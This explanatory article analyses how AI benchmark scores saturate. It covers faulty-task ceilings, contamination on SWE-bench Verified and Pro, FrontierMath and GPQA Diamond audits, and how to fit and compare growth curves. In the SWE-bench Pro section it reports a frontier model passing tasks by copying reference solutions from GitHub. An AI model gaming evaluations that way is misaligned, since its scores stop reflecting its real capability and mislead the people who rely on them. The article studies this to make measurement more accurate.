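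This is *contamination*, the presence of test material in a model's training data. To look for it more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the original fix, and up to 15 turns to get another model to reproduce them. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so the results show that the models had memorised some tasks but not how much this raised their scores.

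Contamination can raise the ceiling that faulty tasks impose. A model that has memorized the fix for a sound task gets the same mark as one that works it out. But when the tests require a name that the task doesn't state, memorization is one of the few ways to pass, so contamination raises $q$. If all 31 of GPT-5.2's surprising passes were among the 82 faulty tasks, its $q$ was 38% and the ceiling had already risen from 83.6% to about 90%.

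OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", although its page still gives the older estimate of 5% to 10%.

Scores then went through the supposed ceiling. Vals AI ran successive Claude Opus models on all 500 tasks in the same minimal harness:

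| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

Seventeen of the 88 results on Vals AI's final list are above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 that OpenAI judged faulty, the model passed the other 67, so its $q$ was at least 67/82, or about 82%.

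Several things could have produced this. Models may have memorized more of the fixes, or become better at guessing what a project's developers would have done, which is partly a real skill. OpenAI's reviewers may have judged some tasks to be flawed when they were only difficult. The benchmark may also have changed, since maintainers keep repairing tasks and test environments after release. *TestJack* (2026), a study of how coding benchmarks grade solutions, specifies the exact version of each benchmark it examines for this reason. The scores alone can't separate these causes, but rerunning Claude Opus 5 on the 82 tasks and reading its reasoning, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2, would help.

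The ceiling was not 83.6%, so a hard limit at that level did not cause the slow gains before February 2026.

### SWE-bench Pro: more broken tasks, higher scores

SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI, has longer tasks from a different set of projects, and 731 of them are public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

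That post, from July 2026, also describes an audit. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks. Software engineers, five to a task, found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and it no longer recommends the benchmark.

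With $e = 0.30$, the formula gives $q \ge (0.803 - 0.70)/0.30 = 0.34$. The best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, it passed 58% of the broken ones.

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI also counts tasks as broken when their tests check too little of the requested feature, and models can pass those with incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. Excluding those tasks from the 34.1% they judged broken leaves 24.7% with faults that should make a model fail. This raises the limit to 75.3%, still five points below the best score.

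Copying is another possibility, and there is strong evidence that it happens. While preparing a repaired version of the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had solved 351 tasks by copying the reference solution word for word from GitHub, where the projects are hosted. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. They also cite a separate repair effort, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. The reference solution passes the tests however unfair they are, so a model that copies it has a $q$ near 1. OpenAI doesn't describe the conditions behind the 80.3%, so outsiders can't tell how much copying contributed to it.

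The third explanation is that the audit was too harsh. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, removed a task only when published evidence showed a fault in that specific task. This took out 113 of the 731. The choice of audit decides whether there is a puzzle at all:

| Audit | Tasks judged faulty | $1-e$ | Smallest $q$ consistent with 80.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One to More, More to One* | 113 (15.5%) | 84.5% | 0% |
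| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 (27.4%) | 72.6% | 28% |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 (34.1%) | 65.9% | 42% |

Morph, a company that sells coding tools, lists a later, developer-reported score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is above all three limits, even the one from the mildest audit. But no score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, where Scale runs the models itself, is above 61.5%. Those scores are below every limit in the table, so we can't learn anything about $q$ from them.

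### What happened when Scale repaired the tasks

Dan and colleagues then fixed the faults. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging reported problems, and a final review covered the whole set. If an instruction left out something the tests required, they added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a better check than another opinion because it shows directly that a competent solver can pass.

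The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. That share can't serve as the error rate in the formula, because for 223 of the repaired tasks the only specific change was to the grading files, such as running the relevant tests instead of a project's entire test suite, and another 15 had their instructions reworded although they had no defect. Unstated requirements, the typical fault that causes a correct solution to be marked wrong, affected 141 tasks, or 19% of the benchmark.

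Claude Opus 5 failed four of the 642 remaining tasks, for a score of 99.4%. The lowest of the eleven systems tested scored 87.2%. So the ceiling of the repaired benchmark is close to 100%.

The 99.4% probably overstates Claude Opus 5's ability a little. The team looked for faults by closely examining tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 failed, so those models' failures were more likely than others' to lead to a repair or a removal. The new instructions also contain more information than the old ones. A model could also reproduce the fix from memory, even though blocking the network stops it from downloading the fix.

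### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath is closer to the simple case of $q = 0$. Its problems require an exact answer, usually a number or formula, so a model that reasons correctly will almost never match the key when the key is wrong.

The investment site Value The Markets reports in *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* that the benchmark's error rate was originally estimated at 7% to 10%. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, after human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that, of 350 problems, 135 were corrected and 12 were removed, or 42% in total.

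If a third of the old problems had fatal errors and no model matched a wrong answer, the old ceiling was about 67%. The frontier score of 25% in August 2025 would then mean that the model solved about 37% of the sound problems. If all the corrected and removed problems were unsolvable as scored, the ceiling was 58% and the adjusted score would be 43%. Any curve fitted to the old scores with an assumed ceiling near 100% underestimated how far up the curve models already were.

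The correction raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to the news aggregator backlist in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The formula predicts this because, with $q$ near zero, the faults shrink every model's score by the same factor, so fixing them raises the scores without changing their order.

The early estimate may have been so far off partly because nobody had a reliable second set of answers to compare with the key. A weak model's wrong answers are no evidence against the key, but when several strong models independently reach the same answer and it differs from the key, there is reason to recheck the label.

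Humanity's Last Exam seems to have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues' automated auditor reported major faults in 137 of 500 sampled questions, or 27%, compared with 5 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. The exam's makers filtered out questions that the models of the day could answer, which would explain a high rate, because a model is nearly always marked wrong when the key is wrong. For example, if 50 of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong key and the filter model solves 80% of the sound ones, the filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, along with all 50 faulty ones. This raises the error rate from 5% to 21%.

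### Older audits

Researchers audited three earlier benchmarks in much the same way. The best models passed the useful range of all three some time ago, but the audits still show how the effect of correcting label errors varies.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that dominated research on image recognition in the 2010s. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels and paid online workers to check them. It estimated that at least 6% of the labels in the validation set were wrong. On the mislabelled images, larger networks tended to agree with the wrong labels more than smaller ones did, because they had learned the labellers' habits. Here $q$ was above zero because the networks reproduced labelling errors, and correcting those errors could reverse a ranking of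 models.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) describes an expert review of 100 questions in each subject. It estimates an overall error rate of 6.5%, but 57% of the virology questions reviewed had errors. A ceiling based on the overall rate would be far too high for virology.

GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic problems. In *GSM8K-Platinum*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked the 219 of its 1,319 test problems that at least one leading model had got wrong. They removed 110, mostly for ambiguity, and corrected the answers to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B had each made 45 errors on the old version, but they made 2 and 17 on the new one. The faulty problems had hidden a large difference between the two models. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made only 45 errors on the old version, it must have passed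 at least 75 of the 120 faulty problems. Ambiguity had therefore lowered the ceiling much less than the number of faults suggests.

### Choosing a ceiling

The best verified score sets a lower limit on the ceiling, apart from a little noise. An audit can set an upper limit if it publishes the list of faulty items. Anyone with per-item results can then subtract from 100% only the faulty items that every strong model fails. Without such a list, $1-e$ is a pessimistic guess, and it gets worse when the audit's faults include weak tests or when models may have seen the solutions. Fitting the curve can also give an estimate of the ceiling, but this has problems of its own.

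Wang and colleagues report five faulty questions in GPQA Diamond, 2.5% of the total, which implies a ceiling of 97.5% if models fail all five. Automated auditors miss some faulty questions and flag some sound ones, so a ceiling anywhere from about 96% to 98% is defensible. The 95% used in the examples so far is slightly too low, since two models on Vals AI's list have scored above it. Raising the ceiling to 97.5% lowers the logit of Grok 4's 87% from 2.05 to 1.78, and the rate of progress from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Grok 4 from 2.3 to 2.1 logits a year.

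## Choosing and fitting a curve

After settling on a floor and ceiling, anyone fitting a curve to a score history still has to choose a formula. Several formulas produce a slow start, a climb and a plateau, and others describe only part of that shape. Most frontier histories have about ten points, so there is often little evidence for choosing one formula over another.

### The candidates

In the table, $c$ is the floor, $L$ the ceiling, $t$ the date in years and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution.

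| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $y = a + bt$ | The score gains the same number of points every year |
| Clipped line | $y = a + bt$, cut off at $c$ and $L$ | The same, until the score reaches the floor or ceiling |
| Log of the score | $\ln y = a + rt$ | The score grows by the same percentage every year |
| Log of the error rate | $\ln(1-y) = a - rt$ | The error rate shrinks by the same percentage every year |
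| Logistic | $y = c + \frac{L-c}{1+e^{-k(t-m)}}$ | Growth is proportional to the share climbed times the share left |
| Cumulative normal | $y = c + (L-c)\,\Phi\left(\frac{t-m}{s}\right)$ | Capability grows steadily and item difficulties are normally distributed |
| Gompertz | $y = c + (L-c)\,e^{-e^{-g(t-m)}}$ | The rise is steepest 37% of the way up and has a long, slow finish |

In the Gompertz formula, $m$ is the date of the steepest rise, which comes before the halfway point. In the logistic and cumulative normal curves, the steepest rise is at the halfway point.

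Each of the two log-linear forms approximates one end of a logistic curve. Far below its midpoint, a logistic curve rises above its floor almost exponentially, at rate $k$. Far above the midpoint, the gap to its ceiling shrinks almost exponentially, at the same rate. So a straight line on a log scale can fit a benchmark that is still near one end, but it fails once the history covers both. On GPQA Diamond, the frontier error rate fell from 69% to 46% in the year to June 2024, then to 13% in about another year. The rate $r$ tripled, from 0.4 to 1.2 per year.

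A score of zero also has no logarithm. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises several exponential charts, including one for a set of pencil puzzles that seems to leave out its oldest model, perhaps because that model solved none of them. Omitting that model removes the slow start from the fit.

People often justify their choice of S-curve with reasons that fit any S-curve. *Generalizations of the M&M Game* (2025), a mathematics paper about coin flipping, adopts a Gompertz curve because its simulated probabilities rise slowly at first, speed up and then level off. That describes the logistic and cumulative normal curves equally well. *EdgeBench* uses a more discriminating check, which is where the rise is steepest. A steepest point halfway up suggests a logistic or cumulative normal curve, one about 37% of the way up suggests a Gompertz, and one about 63% of the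 way up suggests a Weibull, which speeds up late. GPQA Diamond's frontier rose fastest between o1-mini (62%, September 2024) and o1 (77%, December 2024). With a ceiling of 97.5%, that is between 51% and 72% of the way up, which counts against the Gompertz curve, although the gap between two neighbouring records is a noisy measure.

### Least squares and binomial likelihood

Least squares chooses the parameters that make the sum of the squared gaps between scores and curve as small as possible:

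$$\text{RSS} = \sum_i \left(y_i - f(t_i)\right)^2.$$

Fitting the curve to the scores themselves is better than fitting a line to their logits, because small errors near the floor and ceiling would dominate the line. The line is still useful for getting starting values for the curve.

Least squares treats a one-point gap as equally serious everywhere. The alternative uses the fact that a score is a count of correct answers. If a benchmark has $n$ items and the curve gives the chance of success, the log-likelihood of the scores is, up to a constant,

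$$\ln \ell = \sum_i n\left[\,y_i \ln f(t_i) + (1-y_i)\ln(1-f(t_i))\,\right],$$

and the best parameters are those that make it largest. Binomial likelihood gives more weight to scores near 0% and 100%, because chance moves them less. On a benchmark of fixed size, a score of 87% counts about twice as much as a score of 31%, and a score of 99% would count 25 times as much as one of 50%. The method also breaks down if the curve goes outside the range from 0% to 100% at any of the dates, which is a useful safeguard.

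Some models are better or worse than the trend, but a binomial fit assumes that all scatter around the curve comes from luck with the items. If the scatter is larger than sampling can explain, the binomial intervals are too narrow.

### When to fix the floor and ceiling

A logistic curve has four parameters if none are fixed, and eight data points are too few to estimate all four well. The floor rarely needs fitting, because the answer format or a trivial baseline usually determines it.

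The ceiling is harder to estimate. Several points on a real plateau can locate it, but without a plateau the data contain almost no information about it, and an outside estimate from an audit or from the best verified score is more reliable. That estimate is also uncertain, so it helps to fit the curve at two or three plausible ceilings and report how much the result changes.

### Fitting GPQA Diamond

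Epoch AI's table of its own GPQA Diamond runs contains 12 record-setting scores between June 2023 and July 2025. Grok 4 set the last of these records, and the table ends in September 2025. Vals AI has newer scores, but they come from a different set-up, in which o1 gets 73% instead of the 77% it gets in Epoch AI's runs, so adding them to this history would mix two series.

With the floor at 25% and the ceiling at 97.5%, a straight line through the 12 logits has a slope of 1.9 per year and crosses zero on 1 August 2024. A fitting routine starts from these values and adjusts them until the sum of squares stops falling.

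If the ceiling is also fitted, its estimate is 103%. The scores were still climbing in mid-2025, so they don't keep the estimate below 100%. The 95% interval for the ceiling runs from about 91% to beyond 125%, and the interval for the rate runs from about 1.3 to 2.4 per year. The impossible estimate is a sign that the history is too short to determine the ceiling, and is not evidence about GPQA Diamond itself.

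Fixing the ceiling at 97.5%, the estimate from the last section, raises the sum of squares by only 8% and gives much tighter results:

- The midpoint is 8 August 2024, with a 95% interval from mid-July to the end of August.
- The rate is 2.0 per year, give or take 0.26.
- At the midpoint the score rises by 36 points a year, give or take 5.

| Date | Model | Score | Fitted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
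| 13 Jun 2023 | GPT-4 | 31% | 31.5% | −0.5 |
| 11 Jul 2023 | Claude 2 | 35% | 32.5% | +2.5 |
| 6 Nov 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 42% | 38.1% | +3.9 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 46.2% | +0.8 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 49% | 52.7% | −3.7 |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 56.4% | −2.4 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 62% | 64.6% | −2.6 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 77% | 73.7% | +3.3 |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 79.3% | +0.7 |
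| 25 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 81.4% | +2.6 |
| 5 Jun 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (update) | 85% | 85.8% | −0.8 |
| 9 Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | 87% | 87.5% | −0.5 |

Using a binomial likelihood instead moves the midpoint two days earlier and leaves the rate at 2.0. The method makes little difference here because no score is very close to 0% or 100%.

The choice of ceiling matters more for some results than for others:

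| Ceiling | Rate per year | Midpoint | Points a year at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.1 | 24 July 2024 | 37 |
| 97.5% | 2.0 | 8 August 2024 | 36 |
| 100% | 1.9 | 24 August 2024 | 36 |
| 103% (free) | 1.8 | 11 September 2024 | 35 |

A higher ceiling gives a lower fitted rate and a later midpoint. The steepest gain in points per year hardly changes, because the data cover that part of the curve well. For a history like this one, that gain is safer to quote than the rate or midpoint, either of which should be reported with its ceiling.

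### Why the intervals are too narrow

The intervals above assume that the gaps between scores and curve are independent of one another, which isn't true of a running maximum. Each record has to beat the previous one, so a score raised by luck keeps out later, slightly lower scores that weren't. Every model also answers the same 198 questions, so an unusually easy set would raise all the scores, and the fit couldn't detect it. Neighbouring records sometimes come from the same company's successive models, or from the same new technique.

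The differences in the table show some of this. They come in runs of three positive, three negative, then three positive again. The correlation between one difference and the next is about 0.26. By a common rule of thumb, 12 points with that correlation give about as much information as seven independent ones, which would widen the interval for the rate from ±0.26 to about ±0.34. With so few points, the correlation is a rough estimate.

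Sampling the running maximum once a month makes the problem worse. It produces 26 points from the same history, and the routine then reports intervals roughly a third narrower, although the extra 14 points contain no new information.

The overall scatter is small. A standard measure of it, the sum of squared differences each divided by its binomial variance, is 6.3, compared with about 10 expected if item sampling were the only source of error. It is lower partly because the models answered the same questions. So this fit gives no good evidence that GPT-4o fell short of the trend or that o1 beat it.

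### The same scores with other curves

With the floor and ceiling fixed, each candidate curve has two parameters left to fit, so the curves' errors on the 12 scores are comparable. The typical error here is the square root of RSS/10, where 10 is the number of scores minus the two fitted parameters.

| Curve | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.6 |
| Cumulative normal | 2.8 |
| Log of the score | 3.6 |
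| Straight or clipped line | 3.7 |
| Gompertz | 4.1 |
| Log of the error rate | 6.7 |

The logistic curve fits best, but its lead over the cumulative normal is too small to be meaningful. The straight line and the clipped line are the same here because the fitted line stays between the floor and the ceiling over the whole period. That line would have reached 97.5% in early November 2025.

The exponential does about as well as the straight line, even though it passes 100% in September 2025. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* looked at a longer GPQA Diamond history and judged by eye that a line would fit better than the exponential, and a logistic curve better still. Its main evidence was that the exponential overestimated the scores of all eight of the latest models. A run of scores on one side of a curve is a good sign that the curve has the wrong shape, and it is often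 visible before the overall error becomes large. Of the 12 scores here, the last two are both several points below the fitted exponential.

The Gompertz curve does worse than a straight line, mostly because of the fixed ceiling. The curve is steepest early on and then approaches the ceiling slowly, so it can't match the low scores of 2023 and also reach 87% by July 2025. Raising the ceiling to 120% reduces the curve's typical error to about 3 points. A Gompertz curve fitted to scores that are still climbing will therefore tend to give a ceiling that is too high.

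### Comparing curves with different numbers of parameters

When the floor and ceiling are free, the comparison is no longer fair, since a curve with four parameters can bend to fit noise that a line has to miss. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, corrects for this by adding a penalty of 2 for every parameter. For least squares it is

$$\text{AIC} = n \ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + 2K,$$

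where $n$ is the number of points and $K$ the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better, and only differences matter. If one curve's AIC is lower by $\Delta$, the evidence favours it by a factor of about $e^{\Delta/2}$. A difference of 1 gives a factor of 1.6, which is next to nothing, and a difference of 10 gives a factor of about 150.

Krakauer used AIC to compare logistic, Gompertz and linear fits to five histories of frontier scores. The two S-curves, logistic and Gompertz, each had a free floor and ceiling. The scores come mainly from companies' own reports, with Epoch AI data filling gaps for GPQA Diamond. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

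| Benchmark | Lowest AIC | Fitted ceiling | Linear | Gompertz | Logistic | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Logistic | 94% | 27.0 | 26.1 | 25.9 | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Logistic | 92% | 29.6 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 8 |
| HumanEval | Gompertz | 104% | 37.0 | 34.7 | 35.8 | 10 |
| GSM8K | Linear | none | 43.5 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 10 |
| MATH | Linear | none | 36.0 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 9 |

The three curves differ meaningfully in only two of the five rows. For MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, they are within 2.3 of one another, which is too close to tell which fits best. MMLU's fitted ceiling of 94% is close to 93.5%, which is 100% minus the benchmark's estimated error rate. The match may be luck, since the curve has four parameters and was fitted to only seven points.

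The fitted ceiling for HumanEval is 104%, an impossible score. Krakauer takes this to mean that the benchmark has not saturated yet. Because the Gompertz curve approaches its ceiling slowly, it would also produce such a result when past scores show no clear plateau, as happened with GPQA Diamond above.

On MATH, the logistic curve's AIC is 7.5 above the line's, probably because the fitting routine stopped too early or had parameter limits that ruled out the best fit. The gap should never be more than about 4. A logistic curve with its floor and ceiling far outside the data is almost straight, so it can fit any history nearly as well as a line can, and its two extra parameters add only 4 points to its AIC. A logistic curve could therefore do better on MATH than this row shows, though the line would still have the lower AIC or come very close to it.

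That leaves GPQA Diamond, where the logistic curve leads the line by 12.9, a factor of more than 600.

### Whether the GPQA Diamond result survives a correction

AIC's penalty is too small when a history has few points per parameter. The usual remedy is a corrected version:

$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2K(K+1)}{n-K-1}.$$

The extra term is negligible with hundreds of points but dominates with eight, and the result then depends on what counts as a parameter. The logistic curve has four parameters (floor, ceiling, midpoint and rate), but least squares also estimates the size of the scatter around the curve, which the standard convention counts as one more. Krakauer doesn't specify which count he used. For the logistic curve, the extra term is $40/3 = 13.3$ with four parameters and $60/2 = 30$ with five. For the line, it is 2.4 with two and 6 with three.

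| Curve | AIC | AICc, scatter not counted | AICc, scatter counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 16.7 | 30.0 | 46.7 |
| Gompertz | 16.8 | 30.1 | 46.8 |
| Linear | 29.6 | 32.0 | 35.6 |

(If Krakauer left the scatter out of his count, every figure in the last column rises by 2, which changes no comparison.)

If the scatter is not counted as a parameter, the logistic curve leads the line by 2.0, a factor of less than 3 in relative likelihood. The standard count includes the scatter, and the line then leads by 11.1. For MMLU and HumanEval, the line has the lowest corrected value under either count. Krakauer calls conclusions from such a small sample provisional.

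The correction does not show that GPQA Diamond's history is a straight line. If his AIC has the usual least-squares form, the logistic curve missed his eight data points by about 1.7 percentage points on average and the line by about 5. The correction means only that four free parameters could too easily produce that improvement on eight data points. Fixing the floor at 25% and the ceiling at 97.5%, based on knowledge from outside the data, gives the logistic curve as many free parameters as the line, so the penalties cancel however the parameters are counted. On Epoch AI's 12 records, the logistic curve then beats the line by 8.3 in AIC, a likelihood ratio of about 60, or somewhat less after allowing for the correlation between records. It beats the cumulative normal by 1.4.

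### The 92% ceiling

Krakauer's fitted ceiling of 92% for GPQA Diamond is consistent with an Epoch AI estimate, cited by the benchmark catalogue LabIndex, that about 8% of the questions may be invalid.

Both were too low. On Vals AI's list, Gemini 3 Pro reached 91.67% in November 2025, just under the supposed limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 95.45% in February 2026, two months after Krakauer's data end and two months before his paper came out. The list has 17 models above 92%. The standard error at 92% is almost 2 points, so one such score could be luck, but 17 are hard to explain by chance.

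The two estimates agreed for reasons unrelated to the true ceiling. A ceiling fitted as a free parameter tends to land a little above the last few scores if they happen to be close together. The estimate from invalid questions assumed that models fail all of them. An outside estimate of the ceiling is most useful when it is better founded than the fitted one and can therefore replace it.

### Larger comparisons

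One benchmark's history is too short to show which of several similar curves fits best, but combining many benchmarks might make this possible. Ho and colleagues tried this with the 1,324 scores behind their capability scale, plotting scores against capability instead of date. They fitted all the scores twice, first with a sigmoid for each benchmark and then with a line clipped at 0% and 100%. Both versions have 253 parameters.

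| Measure | Sigmoid | Clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| AIC | −6,490 | −6,472 |

R-squared is the share of the variation in scores that a fit explains. The clipped line does slightly better on the first two rows and the sigmoid on the third. The rows seem to measure different things, because two fits to the same data with equal numbers of parameters should rank the same way on all three. An AIC of −6,490 implies a mean squared error of about 0.005 on the scores used for fitting, half the reported figure. The first two rows therefore probably come from the cross-validation that Ho and colleagues also ran, in which they repeatedly hid a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. If so, the sigmoid fits the known scores about 1% better, and the clipped line predicts the hidden scores about 3% better.

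An AIC lead of 18 would normally be decisive, but this one assumes that the 1,324 scores are independent, when they come from only 179 models and 38 sets of questions. Ho and colleagues conclude that the two curves perform similarly well, which seems right.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found a clearer difference, though on yet another axis, the logarithm of the time an agent has spent on a task. It fitted a logistic curve and a straight line to early results in ten categories of tasks, using the same inputs for both, and then predicted the later results. The average error was 2.50 points for the logistic curve and 2.83 for the line, and the logistic curve did better in eight of the ten categories. Predicting later results is a stronger test than AIC, because extra flexibility gives a curve no automatic advantage. But the line had no clipping, so the result is mostly evidence that scores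 bend and doesn't show that the bend is logistic.

More generally, benchmark scores may not be able to single out the logistic curve, because S-curves differ mainly near the floor and the ceiling, where usable scores are fewest and guessing and faulty items cause the most trouble. The problem is worst for new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues believe that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because most of the available scores are still on the flat part at the bottom of the curve. A high R-squared on a few points isn't much reassurance either. When they compared FrontierMath scores on a logit scale with METR's time horizons on a log scale, they got an R-squared of 0.97, but they warned that this might just reflect having only about ten models in common.

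The more alike two curves are, the more data it takes to tell them apart. A logistic curve and a clipped line with the same midpoint and the same slope at that midpoint differ by 12% of the range at the line's corners, or about 9 points on GPQA Diamond. A few reliable scores near the corners would separate them. The logistic and the cumulative normal differ by at most about 0.7 points on GPQA Diamond. The benchmark would need roughly 10,000 questions, instead of its 198, for a difference that small to equal two standard errors of a single score.

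## Measuring how long the rise takes

The *rise time* is easier to interpret than the rate fitted to GPQA Diamond's history, which is 2.0 per year. It is the time scores take to go from 10% to 90% of the way from floor to ceiling. On GPQA Diamond, that means from about 32% to 90%.

On a logistic curve, the logit of the share climbed is $k(t-m)$. It equals $-\ln 9$ when the share is 10% and $\ln 9$ when it is 90%, so

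$$\text{rise time} = \frac{2\ln 9}{k} = \frac{4.39}{k}.$$

The time from 20% to 80% is $2\ln 4/k$, or $2.77/k$. For GPQA Diamond, the 10–90% time is 2.2 years and the 20–80% time is 1.4 years. The 95% interval for the rate gives a 10–90% time of 1.9 to 2.5 years. The 20–80% time is safer to use when guessing or faulty items make scores at the ends of the history unreliable.

Every S-curve has a rise time, so rise times also allow comparisons between benchmarks that follow different curves. The rise time is $2.56s$ for the cumulative normal and $3.08/g$ for the Gompertz curve. Dividing the number of points between 10% and 90% of the range by the top speed underestimates the rise time. For GPQA Diamond, that would be 58 points at 36 points a year, or only 1.6 years.

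### Why not count from publication

Epoch AI writes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. This range is useful for planning a new benchmark, but it reflects both how fast scores rise and how hard the benchmark was at launch.

Suppose two benchmarks each have a rate of 2 per year, a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, so both have a rise time of 2.2 years. If the best model at launch scores 5% on the first and 50% on the second, the top score reaches 90% after 2.6 years on the first and after 1.1 years on the second.

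ARC-AGI-1 is an extreme case. If counted from the benchmark's publication in November 2019, its rise would be one of the slowest in the field, but scores stayed at the floor for most of that time.

### The link to difficulty

If a benchmark's score follows $\sigma(\alpha(C-D))$ and capability grows by $g$ units a year, the rate is $k = \alpha g$. Therefore

$$\text{rise time} = \frac{4.39}{\alpha\,g}.$$

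A benchmark with widely spread difficulty therefore rises slowly, while its average difficulty $D$ shifts the date of the rise but not its length.

Ho and colleagues estimate $g$ at 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They used models released from 2023 to late 2025 that had the highest estimated capability at release. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the estimate to 0.42. The estimate averages over different skills, so progress on any one benchmark can be faster or slower.

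Their paper doesn't list the slopes, except for WinoGrande's, which is 1 and gives a rise time of 8 years. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two slopes for its Capabilities Index, which uses the same formula on a different scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the index and 0.84 units apart on the older scale, so 0.55 units is about 13 index points. The conversion is approximate because the two scales come from different data and fitting methods.

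The toy model in *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, implies a third slope, about 0.20 per index point. It puts a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest tier, at 161.6 index points and a score of 95% at 176.

| Benchmark | Slope per index point | Points from 10% to 90% | Rise time at 13 points a year | Range for 0.45 to 0.67 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
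| WeirdML | 0.08 | 55 | 4.2 years | 3.4 to 5.1 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 0.20 | 21 | 1.6 years | 1.3 to 2.0 years |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 21 | 1.6 years | 1.3 to 2.0 years |

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same estimated difficulty as ARC-AGI, so a model halfway up one curve is halfway up the other. But scores on WeirdML should take more than two and a half times as long to rise. The range in the last column covers only the uncertainty in capability growth, not the uncertainty in the slopes, and the post advises taking its curves "with a huge grain of salt".

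### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1 and uses the same kind of visual puzzle. A system has to produce a whole grid of colours, so the floor is close to zero. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, states that at least two people with no special training solved every task. That makes 100% a reasonable ceiling.

The best score was 3.0% in May 2025, 84.6% in February 2026 and 92.5% in July 2026. In between, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as the best verified commercial model with 37.6%. (It lists systems that add a refinement process around a model separately, and mixing them in would change the history.)

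| Date | Score | Logit | Logits a year since the previous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | −3.48 | |
| November 2025 | 37.6% | −0.51 | 5.9 |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | 1.70 | 8.8 |
| July 2026 | 92.5% | 2.51 | 1.9 |

The rise time estimated from these four scores depends on the method. From the first score to the last, the logit rises by 5.99 in 14 months, or 5.1 a year, which gives $4.39/5.1 = 0.86$ years, or about 10 months. Stopping at February 2026 gives a rate of 6.9 a year and a rise time of under 8 months. A third method draws straight lines between neighbouring logits to estimate when the score passed 10% and 90%. This gives August 2025 and May 2026, between nine and ten months apart. The third method is the best when the history covers both crossings, because it doesn't assume the speed was constant.

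The speed was clearly not constant. It fell from 6.9 logits a year before February 2026 to 1.9 afterwards. Part of that could be sampling error, since the score comes from only 120 tasks. The standard error of a logit is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}},$$

or 0.25 for the February score and 0.35 for the July one. The speed after February could therefore be anywhere from about 0 to 4 logits a year, which is still well below 6.9. Lowering the ceiling to 95% doesn't remove the slowdown either, because the two speeds become 7.4 and 3.6.

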